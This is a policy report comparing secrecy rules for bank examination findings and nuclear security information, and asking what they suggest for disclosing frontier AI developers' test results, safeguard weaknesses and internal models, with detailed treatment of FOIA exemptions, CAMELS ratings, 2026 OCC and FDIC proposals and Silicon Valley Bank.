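# Bank examination secrecy and nuclear security secrecy as models for the oversight of frontier AI

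## What are confidential supervisory information and safeguards information, and why compare them with AI?

Confidential supervisory information (CSI) and safeguards information (SGI) are two classes of record that government overseers use but US law keeps from the public. In banking, CSI consists mainly of what federal examiners write about a bank's weaknesses and the bank's replies. SGI covers the details of how guards, locks and alarms protect nuclear plants and materials. Neither is a military secret, and the agencies that hold these records publish a lot of other information. The Federal Reserve releases the results of its stress tests, which estimate how large banks would fare in a severe recession, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its reactor licensing on public files.

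Bank and nuclear regulators face the same problem. To oversee a risky business, they need its most sensitive information, which often only the firm has. The public needs enough information to judge both the firm and the regulator, who may be lax or mistaken. But some of that information does harm once disclosed, and disclosure can't be undone. Governments now face the same problem with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Bank and nuclear regulators have had decades to decide what to make public and what to keep secret. They have made different choices, with both successes and failures.

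### Supervision and the agencies that carry it out

Supervision is continuing oversight of individual firms by officials who have wide access to information and discretion over how to respond. It differs from regulation, which means writing the rules that a whole industry must follow. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* explains that both are needed because no set of rules can anticipate every risk, so somebody has to look at how each bank manages the risks it takes. Examiners study a bank's business and, when they find it short of funds or handling a risk badly, require it to fix the problem, but they do not run the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Supervising and Regulating Financial Institutions and Activities* describes dedicated teams of full-time examiners who maintain a continuous presence at the largest institutions.

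Officials like to compare bank examiners to referees, as the Atlanta Fed's *Understanding the Fed* (2025) does. The comparison fits except that examiners mostly make their calls in private rather than in front of a crowd, which is the difference that matters most here.

Three federal agencies supervise banks alongside state authorities, and a bank's charter (its licence to operate) largely determines which federal agency supervises it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises state-chartered banks that have joined its system, as well as the holding companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits, supervises the state-chartered banks that have not joined.

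Nuclear power has one main regulator, the NRC, which Congress created as an independent agency in 1974. It oversees commercial plants and other civilian uses of nuclear materials through licensing, inspection and enforcement.

### What the two terms cover

If examiners write to a bank that it has no credible plan for raising cash if its biggest depositors leave, their letter is confidential supervisory information (CSI). The Federal Reserve's legal definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 261.2 Definitions*, covers nonpublic information that the agency creates or obtains in the course of supervising, investigating or taking action against a financial institution, and anything derived from that information. Examination reports and supervisory letters are the standard examples. Because the definition includes derived information, a passage in the bank's board minutes that repeats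 the examiners' criticism is also CSI.

A document that a bank prepares for its own business purposes, such as a cash forecast, is not CSI while it sits in the bank's files, provided it reveals nothing about the supervisors' views. The copy in the Federal Reserve's files is CSI. The secrecy therefore covers the exchange between bank and supervisor more than the facts of the bank's condition. The other agencies word their rules differently, and the OCC (2026) proposed in August to adopt the term CSI for part of what it now calls "non-public OCC information". The law firm Simpson Thacher's memo *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) describes CSI generally as examination and supervisory records that fall under the bank examination privilege, a rule of evidence that lets regulators resist disclosing their opinions to litigants.

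A guard's patrol schedule is an everyday example of SGI. The Department of Defense's *Safeguards Information* lists patrol routes and schedules along with lock combinations and duress codes, the signals a guard under threat can use to quietly raise the alarm. Attackers would learn a lot from a patrol schedule, while people who live near the plant would learn almost nothing about their own safety.

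The NRC's definition of safeguards information (SGI), in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials*, covers detailed security measures for nuclear material, and the location and protection of equipment vital to a plant's safety. It covers other information only if disclosure could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by "significantly increasing the likelihood of sabotage or theft or diversion" of nuclear material. To see SGI, a person must generally pass a background check and need the information for a particular job. According to the NRC's *Information Security*, SGI is handled more like Confidential records, the lowest grade of classified information, than like other sensitive paperwork.

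Whether a record is CSI depends on whether it came from bank supervision, while SGI status depends on what the record contains and what a hostile reader could do with it. An embarrassing but harmless remark in an examination report is therefore CSI, but an embarrassing but harmless fact about a nuclear plant is not SGI.

The AI term "safeguard" is unrelated to nuclear safeguards information. In AI, a safeguard is a measure that stops a model from helping criminals or acting harmfully, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon.

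### Openness as the default

US law treats both kinds of secrecy as exceptions to a general rule of disclosure. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 gives any person a right to obtain federal agency records, for any reason or none. An agency may refuse only if one of nine exemptions applies. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* explains that the agency bears the burden of proof in court, that the judge considers the question afresh, and that the agency must release any non-exempt part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the rest.

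An exemption generally permits an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to. Since 2016, under the Act's "foreseeable harm" standard, an agency may withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release.

Three of the nine exemptions matter here, and *What are the categories of exemptions?*, a page from the federal mine safety agency (MSHA), describes each. Exemption 8 covers bank examining data, which includes CSI. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Exemption 3 covers records protected by another statute, including SGI, because *42 USC 2167* requires the NRC to prohibit its unauthorised disclosure. The NRC therefore has much less choice about releasing SGI than a bank regulator does about releasing an examination report.

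A long dispute over the British bank HSBC shows how much the harm standard matters in practice. An independent monitor had written a report on the bank's controls against money laundering, as part of a deal with prosecutors, and the reporter Jason Leopold asked the Justice Department for it. In 2024 a federal appeals court set aside a ruling in the department's favour and sent the case back. The Department of Justice's *Leopold v. DOJ* (2024) files the decision under exemption 8 and the showing of foreseeable harm. After a more searching review, the department won again and Leopold did not get the report. Berg (2026), in *BuzzFeed Loses Bid To Unseal HSBC Laundering Report*, reported the judge's finding that releasing it, even with passages blacked out, risked making foreign regulators less willing to cooperate.

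FOIA applies only to the federal government's records. Once a private company gives its internal test results to a federal agency, anyone can request them under FOIA. A company deciding whether to share information with a regulator therefore has to consider whether an exemption would protect it. AI developers face the same question about anything they volunteer to the federal government.

### The reasons for secrecy

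According to the Department of Justice guide, courts have found two purposes in exemption 8, and the main one is to prevent panic. A bank lends out most of the money people deposit, so it cannot repay everyone at once. Depositors who expect others to withdraw have good reason to withdraw first, and that expectation can ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived. Publishing frank official criticism of a bank at the wrong moment could create that expectation. Tahyar (2018), in *Are Banking Regulators Special?*, traces the secret examination to an era of frequent bank panics, long before federal deposit insurance. Insurance has since removed most small savers' reason to rush to withdraw, so the argument for secrecy now rests largely on depositors whose balances exceed the insured limit.

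The other purpose courts give for the secrecy is to keep banks candid. A bank that expects its admissions to reach competitors and newspapers will admit less. The OCC adds that examiners must be candid too, and that if they feared setting off a public reaction, they would soften criticism a bank needs to hear. The need for candour can justify secrecy even when there is no risk of a run. Courts have let agencies withhold records about banks that no longer exist, where the secrecy protects the willingness of operating banks to talk.

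The claim about candour is also harder to check than the claim about bank runs, because runs are public and recorded, but there is no record of conversations that never took place.

Nuclear secrecy is mainly meant to avoid helping attackers. The argument for it assumes only that somebody may want to sabotage a plant or steal its material, and would have a better chance with the guards' plans. It does not depend on a theory about how firms or depositors behave. Officials can also use it to decide which details to hide and, up to a point, for how long. The NRC may go as far as classifying information about a physical weakness that a plant has not yet compensated for, even when the plant is not a classified facility. Once the plant has dealt with the weakness, attackers have less to exploit.

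Banks, nuclear companies and AI developers share a fourth reason for secrecy, which is to protect trade secrets. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, along with "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that a company gives the government. The Department of Justice says the exemption serves the government as well as companies, presumably because firms will hand over more to an agency they trust with their secrets. Still, the interest it protects is mainly private. For example, a reactor designer's manufacturing method may deserve protection even if publishing it would endanger nobody.

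Critics suspect that secrecy also serves a purpose no statute mentions, which is to spare officials from scrutiny. Tahyar, a lawyer at the firm Davis Polk, accepts that financial stability justifies some of it but argues that much of the rest protects regulators from accountability, and quotes the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis's 1966 complaint about "secret evidence, secret law, and secret policy" at the banking agencies. Banks have an interest in curbing their supervisors' discretion, so a bank lawyer's view deserves some discount. But the OCC, itself a bank supervisor, conceded part of the point in its 2026 proposal, judging that its current rules put too much weight on confidentiality and hinder government accountability by limiting what the public can learn about its work. According to Simpson Thacher, the OCC's plan and a similar one from the FDIC would chiefly let banks share CSI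 with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking each time. The OCC's proposal offers less to the public, although the OCC (2026) bulletin on it does list the release of certain aged CSI.

### What AI developers know that outsiders do not

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "information asymmetry" between AI developers and everyone else. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development, and how the model did on internal tests. They keep much of this information private. The undisclosed information that matters most for oversight falls into four kinds, and the reasons for secrecy apply more strongly to some than to others.

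The closest AI equivalent of a bank examination finding is the result of a dangerous-capability test, in which a developer checks whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Knowing only the verdict would help an attacker little, but the test materials and the model's successful answers might help a good deal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy on sharing such results. If the company judges that a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it "aims" to tell the appropriate authorities, and what it tells them "may" include test results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality. The evaluators gave this commitment half marks because it says "aims" and "may". A bank has no comparable freedom to decide when to tell its examiners about a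 problem.

Weaknesses in an AI model's safeguards are the closest equivalent to the patrol timetable. If a particular phrasing reliably gets past a model's refusals, publishing it lets anyone with an account use it until the developer finds a fix. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that criminals and state actors already misuse AI systems, and that developers may respond by publishing less about some of the risks to avoid helping people break the safeguards. This is a sound reason to withhold the phrasing, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that testers found a way through.

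The third kind is security arrangements, meaning how a company stops outsiders or its own staff from stealing a model. A model is a large file of numbers, called "weights", and anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Details of the defences would help a thief much as a nuclear plant's security plan would help a saboteur.

The fourth kind is the least visible. Developers build models that they use only inside the company, often to write code or speed up their own AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that such a model may be more capable and valuable than any on sale, making it a prime target for theft. The paper also acknowledges that developers have legitimate trade secrets in how they build and test their systems. Nobody outside the company can try an internal model and report what they find, as independent researchers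 can with a public one, so *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) ranks internal systems as the least transparent to the research community. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) groups the missing information into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Its list is meant both for public documents and for the confidential reports on internal use that rules in California, New York and the European Union call for.

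People sometimes learn about these models by accident. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that staff at the two companies feared their unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Readers had no test results to check that fear against. The public cannot see bank examiners' findings either, but banks do have examiners with the right to enter and inspect them.

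## How does the law keep bank examination findings secret?

Three sets of rules, rather than a single statute, keep examination findings secret. FOIA lets an agency refuse a reporter who asks for them, the agencies' regulations forbid banks from handing them over, and a rule of evidence keeps many of the supervisors' opinions out of lawsuits. Following one examination from start to finish shows where each rule applies.

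### One examination, step by step

Federal law generally requires a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. In September 2026 the agencies made more banks eligible for the 18-month schedule, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks* reported that nearly 200 banks may benefit. At the largest banks, where examiners work all year, the steps below overlap.

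Some weeks before a visit, the examiners send the bank a list of the documents they want, such as loan files, board minutes and internal audits. The bank has no right to refuse. Handing over the documents does not make the bank's own copies confidential supervisory information (CSI). But the agencies treat correspondence such as the list itself as confidential, because it reveals what the examiners are worried about.

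Suppose the examiners conclude that the bank has lent too much to developers of office buildings. They discuss this with the bank's managers and then write it into a report of examination, which they send to the board of directors. Supervisors use the term "matter requiring attention" for a finding that the board must deal with.

The bank's directors, officers and employees can read the report. Who else can read it depends on which agency supervises the bank. Under the OCC's current rule, a bank may also show the report to its lawyers and auditors, and sometimes to a consultant, where its business requires it. The Federal Reserve lets a bank share the report with its affiliates (companies under the same ownership). The FDIC is the strictest of the three. According to its *Disclosure of Information* (2026), a bank may pass certain examination materials to its parent company but needs the agency's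 approval for almost any other disclosure to an outsider. No agency lets a bank show the report to its depositors or ordinary shareholders on its own initiative.

The bank answers with a plan for cutting back its office lending, and the examiners check its progress. If they are dissatisfied, the agency can take informal or formal enforcement action. Informal actions stay private. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) gives the example of a memorandum of understanding, in which the bank promises in writing to fix particular problems. Formal actions, such as fines and cease-and-desist orders, are generally public, though the OCC treats an order that the bank has agreed to as non-public until both sides have signed it. The public therefore tends to learn of a weakness only after private pressure has failed or the agency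 has decided it would be too slow.

The OCC and FDIC have recently narrowed what examiners may formally criticise. In October 2025 they proposed limiting matters requiring attention to material financial risks and substantive breaches of law. On 27 August 2026 they finalised standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and limit how far back examiners may look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The Federal Reserve did not join the 2025 proposal, but it gave its own examiners similar priorities in April 2026.

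### The CAMELS rating

Along with the findings, the bank receives a grade. CAMELS is an acronym for the six things that examiners assess:

- **Capital adequacy**: whether the bank has enough of its owners' money to absorb losses.
- **Asset quality**: how likely borrowers are to repay the bank's loans, and how sound its investments are.
- **Management**: how well the directors and executives run the bank and control its risks.
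- **Earnings**: whether the bank makes enough money, from sources that will last.
- **Liquidity**: whether the bank can raise cash when depositors and lenders want their money back.
- **Sensitivity to market risk**: how badly a change in interest rates or market prices would hurt the bank.

Examiners grade each of the six components from 1 (best) to 5, then give the bank an overall, or composite, grade on the same scale. The composite is a judgement rather than an average, so two banks with the same component grades could in principle receive different composites.

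A grade of 3, 4 or 5 is unsatisfactory. According to Morgan Lewis, a bank with one of these grades pays more for deposit insurance, faces restrictions on its transactions and can expect informal or formal enforcement action. The office lender in the example might have to give up buying a rival, and it would not be allowed to tell the rival that its own rating was the reason.

The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), in which the federal agencies and state regulators coordinate their examinations, recommended the system in 1979 and added the sixth component in 1996. In May, the FFIEC (2026) reported that its review of academic research found that the ratings contain important information about banks that outsiders cannot readily get from balance sheets or other published material. Investors would therefore value the ratings. It is harder to tell whether keeping them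 secret makes supervision work better, which the next section discusses.

Supervisors publish ratings mostly as totals. The Federal Reserve has a separate rating system for the largest institutions, and its latest supervision report counted about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets as well managed (Campbell, 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). Readers cannot tell which banks make up the remaining fifth or so.

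### The 2026 overhaul of the ratings

The FFIEC's May 2026 proposal was the first major revision of CAMELS in 30 years, and it mainly targeted the Management grade. Under existing guidance, examiners should give that grade "special consideration" when they set the composite. The agencies' analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 suggested that Management had influenced the composite more than any other component, particularly in recent years. Banks had complained about its weight. According to Morgan Lewis, many saw the grade as a catch-all for vague criticisms, or for faults that examiners had already counted under another component.

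The proposal would remove the special consideration. Examiners would generally give a Management grade of 3 or worse only if poor risk management had put the bank at material financial risk, its financial reporting was unreliable, it had failed to safeguard its assets, or it had broken the law in a significant way. Findings from specialist reviews, such as those of a bank's computer systems or its controls against money laundering, would affect the rating only if they met a similar test. An examiner who wanted to consider a factor outside the published list would have to explain why in writing.

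The proposal would also remove several factors from the Management grade, including how a bank's managers respond to recommendations from auditors and supervisors. Removing that factor matters more when findings are secret, because investors and customers cannot press a bank to fix problems they don't know about, which leaves only the supervisor to do so. If ignoring recommendations no longer lowers the grade, the supervisor must either wait for the weakness to become a material financial risk or start an enforcement action.

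Critics concentrated on the new test. Banks, credit unions and supervisors all told the FFIEC that leaving its central term, "material financial risk", undefined would cause trouble later (Campbell, 2026, *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*). Morgan Lewis counted 38 uses of the phrase in the proposal and none in the existing system. One of the more substantive comments was that financial materiality is a lagging indicator. Bad controls usually come before losses, so an examiner who has to wait for evidence of material risk may be too late for a private warning to help. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency and head of the OCC, had the opposite worry, that the Management grade would still count the same faults twice.

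On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC (2026) announced the final version of the revised CAMELS rating system, which keeps the basic structure and ties the grades to factors that materially affect a bank's condition. The FFIEC can only recommend the system to its members. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reports that OCC examiners will keep using the old system until the OCC adopts changes through its own process, and that Gould expects to issue a proposal shortly.

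The FFIEC says the revision makes ratings more transparent, meaning that banks will know more clearly what examiners are grading them on. Some commenters on the May draft suggested publishing each bank's composite grade after 90 or 180 days, but the grades remain confidential.

### Why a FOIA request fails

A reporter who hears rumours about the office lender can ask the OCC for the examination report under FOIA. The OCC will almost certainly refuse under exemption 8. This exemption covers material "contained in or related to" examination, operating or condition reports that a bank supervisor writes or uses.

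Courts have read the words "related to" broadly. In *Consumers Union v. Heimann* (1978), a consumer group sought examiners' findings on whether banks had followed the rules for explaining the cost of credit. The information had little to do with whether a bank might fail, yet the federal appeals court in Washington held that the exemption covered it. In a 2014 decision in a case that the law firm Williams & Connolly brought against the OCC, a federal judge wrote that the exemption "casts a wide net of non-disclosure". It covers any document with a logical connection to an examination report, whether the document contains an examiner's opinions or plain facts. The main limit on the exemption is the foreseeable-harm standard of 2016.

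The bank has a copy of the report too, however, and nothing in FOIA prevents the bank from giving that copy to the reporter.

### Who owns the report?

The agencies close this gap with their own regulations in Title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations: part 4 for the OCC, part 261 for the Federal Reserve and part 309 for the FDIC. These forbid banks from disclosing supervisory information except as the agency allows. Unusually, they also treat the information as the agency's property. Under the OCC's current rule, for example, non-public OCC information belongs to the OCC wherever it is held. The government therefore owns the examination report in a bank's safe, even though the report is about the bank and the bank's fees paid for the examination.

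Because of this claim, a bank is supposed to notify its supervisor when someone suing it demands the report, and to send that person to the supervisor. Under the FDIC's rules, a litigant must apply to the FDIC before issuing a subpoena, and the FDIC's general counsel decides the request. The agency therefore rules first on whether its own work will be disclosed in court.

Courts have not fully accepted this arrangement. In *In re Bankers Trust* (1995), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that Congress had not empowered the Federal Reserve to tell a bank to disobey a court's order to produce documents. The bank had the reports, and the ordinary rules of evidence-gathering applied, though the Federal Reserve could still claim privilege in court. In August 2026, the OCC proposed a similar rule that would let a person disclose the information under a federal court's order, provided the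 OCC had been given a chance to oppose it.

The same proposal would narrow the OCC's claim to own non-public information. The OCC would own the information in its own possession, but its property right over information held by anyone else would extend only as far as its restrictions on sharing that information. For instance, if the rules allowed a bank to share a report with an affiliate, the OCC could not use its ownership to block or limit the sharing.

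State supervisors also examine state-chartered banks and have their own secrecy rules, so one bank's files can hold confidential information from both a state agency and the FDIC. In its comment on the FDIC's proposal, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) warned that banks could mistake some of the states' information for the FDIC's and release it by accident.

### Is leaking a finding a crime?

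If an examination report is government property, passing it on without permission might be theft. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 641, makes it a crime to steal a federal record or "thing of value", or to dispose of one without authority. The maximum sentence is ten years. The OCC's current rules cite the statute as a possible source of penalties for unlawful disclosure. In 2015 a former New York Fed employee and a former Goldman Sachs banker pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft of government property, after the first had given the second confidential supervisory documents.

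The legal basis for such charges has since weakened. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court overturned the fraud convictions of officials who had closed traffic lanes to punish a mayor, because they had misused regulatory power but not tried to obtain property. Two years later, in *United States v. Blaszczak*, an appeals court applied that reasoning to leaked government plans for Medicare payment rates. The Justice Department itself told the court that confidential government information must typically have economic value in the government's own hands to count as property under the fraud statutes, and that a related analysis applies to a "thing of value" under section 641. An examination report could be worth a lot of money to a share trader, but its value to the OCC lies in supervising the bank, which is the kind of value the department said was not enough.

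The OCC now proposes to remove the reference to section 641. It argues that the threat of prison has deterred banks from sharing information lawfully, and even from asking for permission. It adds that the Justice Department, not the OCC, decides whom to prosecute. The OCC would still refer a leak for prosecution in extraordinary circumstances and would keep its civil powers, including fines. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) notes that the FDIC's proposal contains no such change.

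A separate law, 18 U.S.C. 1906, makes it a crime for examiners to reveal the names of a bank's borrowers, or the collateral for their loans, without permission. This law does not depend on who owns the information.

### What the public and investors can see

Much information about banks is public despite these rules. Every quarter, each bank files a call report, a detailed financial statement that gives its loans, deposits, profits and overdue debts, and anyone can read it online. Agencies publish final enforcement orders under 12 U.S.C. 1818(u), although an agency may delay publishing one if it finds in writing that publication would seriously threaten a bank's safety. The Federal Reserve also publishes the results of its stress tests of the largest banks.

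One examination grade is also public. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, supervisors assess how well a bank meets the credit needs of the places where it does business, including poorer neighbourhoods, and they must publish the grade with their reasons. Congress evidently saw no danger in publishing a bad grade, which is unlikely to start a run on the bank the way a bad liquidity grade might.

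The secrecy rules are most awkward for banks that are publicly traded or have a publicly traded parent. Securities law requires such companies to report regularly on their condition, including known trends that are likely to affect their results. The office lender must therefore tell investors how much it has lent to developers, how many of them have fallen behind and how much it expects to lose, but it is not allowed to tell them that its supervisor has criticised the lending or downgraded the bank. The bank can meet both obligations as long as the facts about its business remain separate from the supervisor's opinion of them, and the agencies' definitions make roughly this distinction.

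A downgrade can matter to investors because it can raise a bank's costs and block its plans, but the bank may not disclose it. The Supreme Court eased this problem somewhat in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), which held that pure silence does not violate the main rule against securities fraud, though a half-truth does. Registration statements for new shares are subject to stricter rules. A bank with a poor rating is fairly safe if it says nothing about its supervisors. If it boasts of its good relations with them, it has told a half-truth that it is not allowed to correct.

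### The bank examination privilege

Shareholders who suspect that a bank misled them will want the examination report as evidence that its managers knew the truth. FOIA's exemption 8 lets the supervisor withhold the report, but shareholders can still demand it in a lawsuit. The supervisor can then invoke the bank examination privilege, which judges created and which is considerably weaker than exemption 8.

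The leading case is *In re Subpoena Served upon the Comptroller* (1992), in which shareholders suing a bank holding company sought papers from its supervisors. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted that supervision is a continuing exchange between examiner and bank that depends on both speaking freely. It therefore recognised the bank examination privilege, but with two limits.

First, the privilege protects only the supervisors' opinions and recommendations. They must hand over purely factual material if they can separate it from the rest. In the example, the number of office loans in default is a fact, and the remark that management underestimates the danger is an opinion. Much of an examination report falls between the two. An examiner who classes a loan as doubtful is making a judgement, but that judgement rests on facts about the borrower and soon becomes a figure in the accounts.

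Second, a court can order the release of opinions too if there is good cause. The judge weighs how relevant the evidence is, whether the same information is available elsewhere, how serious the case is and what part the government plays in it. The judge also considers whether officials will become timid if they know their confidences can be broken, which weighs against disclosure. Judges often read the documents in private before deciding, and they can restrict who sees what they release.

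The bank examination privilege belongs to the supervising agency, and only the agency can waive it. A bank cannot use the privilege to withhold its own documents. A bank accused of recklessness also cannot produce a favourable examination report in its defence unless the agency agrees.

### How banks keep their own privileges

A different privilege, the one between lawyer and client, protects the bank. Communications between the two are normally confidential, but a client who voluntarily shows them to an outsider usually loses that protection against everyone. Examiners might ask, for example, for a lawyer's memo on whether the bank has broken the money-laundering laws. If the bank handed it over, its customers' lawyers could later demand the same memo.

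Since 2006, a bank that gives information to a supervisor in the course of supervision has not waived any privilege it may claim against others (12 U.S.C. 1828(x)). The supervisor can therefore read a privileged memo and act on it without giving private litigants any new right to see it. The protection now covers information given to federal banking agencies, state supervisors, foreign banking authorities and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees how financial firms treat their customers.

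Companies in most other industries have no equivalent of the non-waiver rule. Most federal appeals courts to consider the question have held that a company that voluntarily gives a privileged memo to an investigating agency, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, can no longer withhold it from private litigants. Of all the rules in this section, the non-waiver rule harms the public least, because it hides nothing that was previously open and lets the supervisor see papers that a well-advised bank would otherwise fight to withhold.

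### The FDIC and OCC proposals of 2026

The FDIC published its plan to rewrite part 309 on 30 June 2026, and the OCC published its plan to rewrite part 4 on 5 August. The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026) later moved the agency's comment deadline to 5 October, the same day as the OCC's. Neither agency appears to have issued a final rule by early December, so the current rules still apply.

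Both agencies want to let banks share confidential information in common business situations without asking permission first. The FDIC argues that waiting for approval achieves little because it routinely approves many requests. Most recipients would have to sign a confidentiality agreement that the agency could enforce in court.

| Who or what | FDIC proposal | OCC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | Yes | Yes |
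| Service providers | Yes, including financial technology firms | Yes, if incorporated in the US; the bank keeps a log |
| Majority shareholder | Yes | Under consideration |
| Future senior executives | After a job offer | During interviews, one candidate at a time, if the board approves |
| Possible merger partners | Three in five years; no cap once there is a written merger agreement | Up to three for each deal |
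| Non-profit bodies | The FDIC only asks for views | Yes, for anonymised totals or a trade association's advocacy |
| Records over 25 years old | The bank may disclose them | The OCC generally releases them on a FOIA request |

The OCC would also divide the information it may withhold under FOIA into two classes. One set of restrictions now covers all of it. CSI would mean only the information that falls under exemption 8, or under exemption 5 (which covers the government's privileged internal papers) because of the bank examination privilege. Other information, such as confidential details of the OCC's own finances, would be non-public but not CSI. The new freedom to share would apply to CSI, and the OCC would still decide case by case what to do with the rest.

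The OCC's plan to share examination reports with merger partners and consultants carries a legal risk, because showing privileged material to outsiders can waive the privilege. The OCC argues that privilege survives disclosure to someone with a common interest, and that these people share its interest in good supervision. It notes that some courts have extended this idea to prospective business partners. But a merger partner may be interested in a bank's weaknesses more for their effect on the price than for the sake of supervision. Judges created the privilege, so they will also decide whether the OCC's argument holds.

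Only the last two rows of the table offer the public much. Under the OCC's plan, a university could collect findings from many banks and publish anonymised research on them, which might give outsiders their first systematic view of what examiners criticise. But each bank would choose whether to take part, and banks with a grievance against their examiners would have the strongest reason to do so, so the findings collected could be unrepresentative. A trade association could also use the material to lobby for lighter supervision.

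The two 25-year rules would work differently. Under the OCC's version, anyone could file a FOIA request, and the OCC would withhold an old record only if an exemption applied and it also had good cause, such as personal details in the record. The OCC reasons that disclosure after so long carries little risk of discouraging candour, since most of the people involved will have left and most of the criticisms will be out of date. It is still asking whether to adopt the rule and whether 25 years is the right period. The FDIC's version would let the bank or its parent company choose whether to disclose old records, unless the FDIC objected. A bank has little reason to publish old criticism of itself, and one that has since failed may have nobody left to do so. Even under the OCC's version, examination reports from the 2008 financial crisis would not reach the 25-year mark until 2033.

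## Does secrecy make bank supervision work better?

Defenders of keeping examination findings secret argue that banks talk more freely to examiners who will not repeat what they hear, that examiners write more bluntly for a small audience, and that depositors cannot panic over a bad rating they never see. Researchers could in principle test each of these claims about behavior, but the evidence is thin given how old the system is, partly because secrecy keeps most researchers from seeing the files.

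### What the defenders' claims predict

The judges who recognised the bank examination privilege in 1992 gave the fullest statement of the argument that secrecy makes banks more candid. They wrote that supervision "depends vitally upon the quality of communication" between bank and regulator. Examiners can demand any document they like, so they could get the loan files without secrecy. But secrecy may help them learn things a document request would miss, such as a treasurer's private doubts about a forecast. If the argument is right, making examinations public would lead banks to volunteer less and examiners to discover problems later.

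The argument about examiners predicts that confidential findings are plain and urgent, and that the same officials would write more vaguely for the public.

If the argument about runs is right, depositors, particularly those with more than the insured limit of $250,000, will withdraw their money after a regulator publishes bad news. This matters most if the bank could have been saved. A run on an insolvent bank brings forward a loss that somebody was going to bear anyway, and waiting can make the loss bigger.

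### Conti-Brown's case against secrecy

Peter Conti-Brown, a historian of bank supervision, criticizes its secrecy in Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information*. He accepts that supervision needs some privacy, but thinks the present rules give public accountability almost no weight.

Secrecy hurts customers, he argues, because examiners who find fraud, racial profiling or tricks such as reordering customers' payments to collect more fees often choose not to disclose them. It hurts investors because a bank can withhold bad news that any other listed company would have to reveal. It also hurts well-run banks, which are not allowed to show investors a good examination report, and a bank that thinks its examiners are wrong cannot argue the point in public. Scholars have been refused records more than a hundred years old, and agencies have deliberately destroyed other records.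 As a result, hardly anybody outside the agencies can judge whether supervisors are doing their job.

Conti-Brown has an interest in the outcome because he wants these files for his own research, but his complaint on behalf of customers is still the hardest for defenders of secrecy to answer. News that a bank reorders payments to collect fees might embarrass the bank, but it gives depositors no reason to fear for their money. His complaint on behalf of investors assumes that they would use the information, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank casts some doubt on that.

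### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its clients deposited the money they had raised, and it put much of that money into long-term government-backed bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value as clients began to draw down their deposits. California's regulator closed SVB on 10 March 2023, when the bank and its parent company had about $212 billion in assets.

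Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, published a review led by Michael Barr, the vice chair for supervision. The Federal Reserve also released many of its examination reports and letters behind the review, which would normally stay secret. The public could therefore compare what examiners had told a large bank in private with what happened to it.

The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review counts 31 unresolved safety-and-soundness findings when SVB failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Grouped by subject, the Federal Reserve list looks like this:

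| Subject | Open findings | Oldest dates from |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, data and information security | 13 | June 2019 |
| Liquidity | 6 | November 2021 |
| Board, risk management and internal audit | 3 | May 2022 |
| Lending and credit losses | 3 | August 2021 |
| Outside vendors | 2 | February 2021 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 | June 2022 |
| Interest-rate risk | 1 | November 2022 |
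| Trust services | 1 | November 2022 |

Nearly half of the findings had been open for at least 16 months. Supervisors had classed 12 of the 31 as "matters requiring immediate attention", a more urgent grade than the ordinary "matter requiring attention", and one of these dated from June 2020.

Examiners identified some of SVB's weaknesses before the run. According to Reuters' summary of the letters, they told the bank in November 2021 that it was unrealistic to assume all its deposits would behave alike, and that it had not tested whether it could borrow from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility. Sixteen months later, during the run, SVB had still not made a test transaction there and could not move its bonds to the Fed quickly enough to borrow against them.

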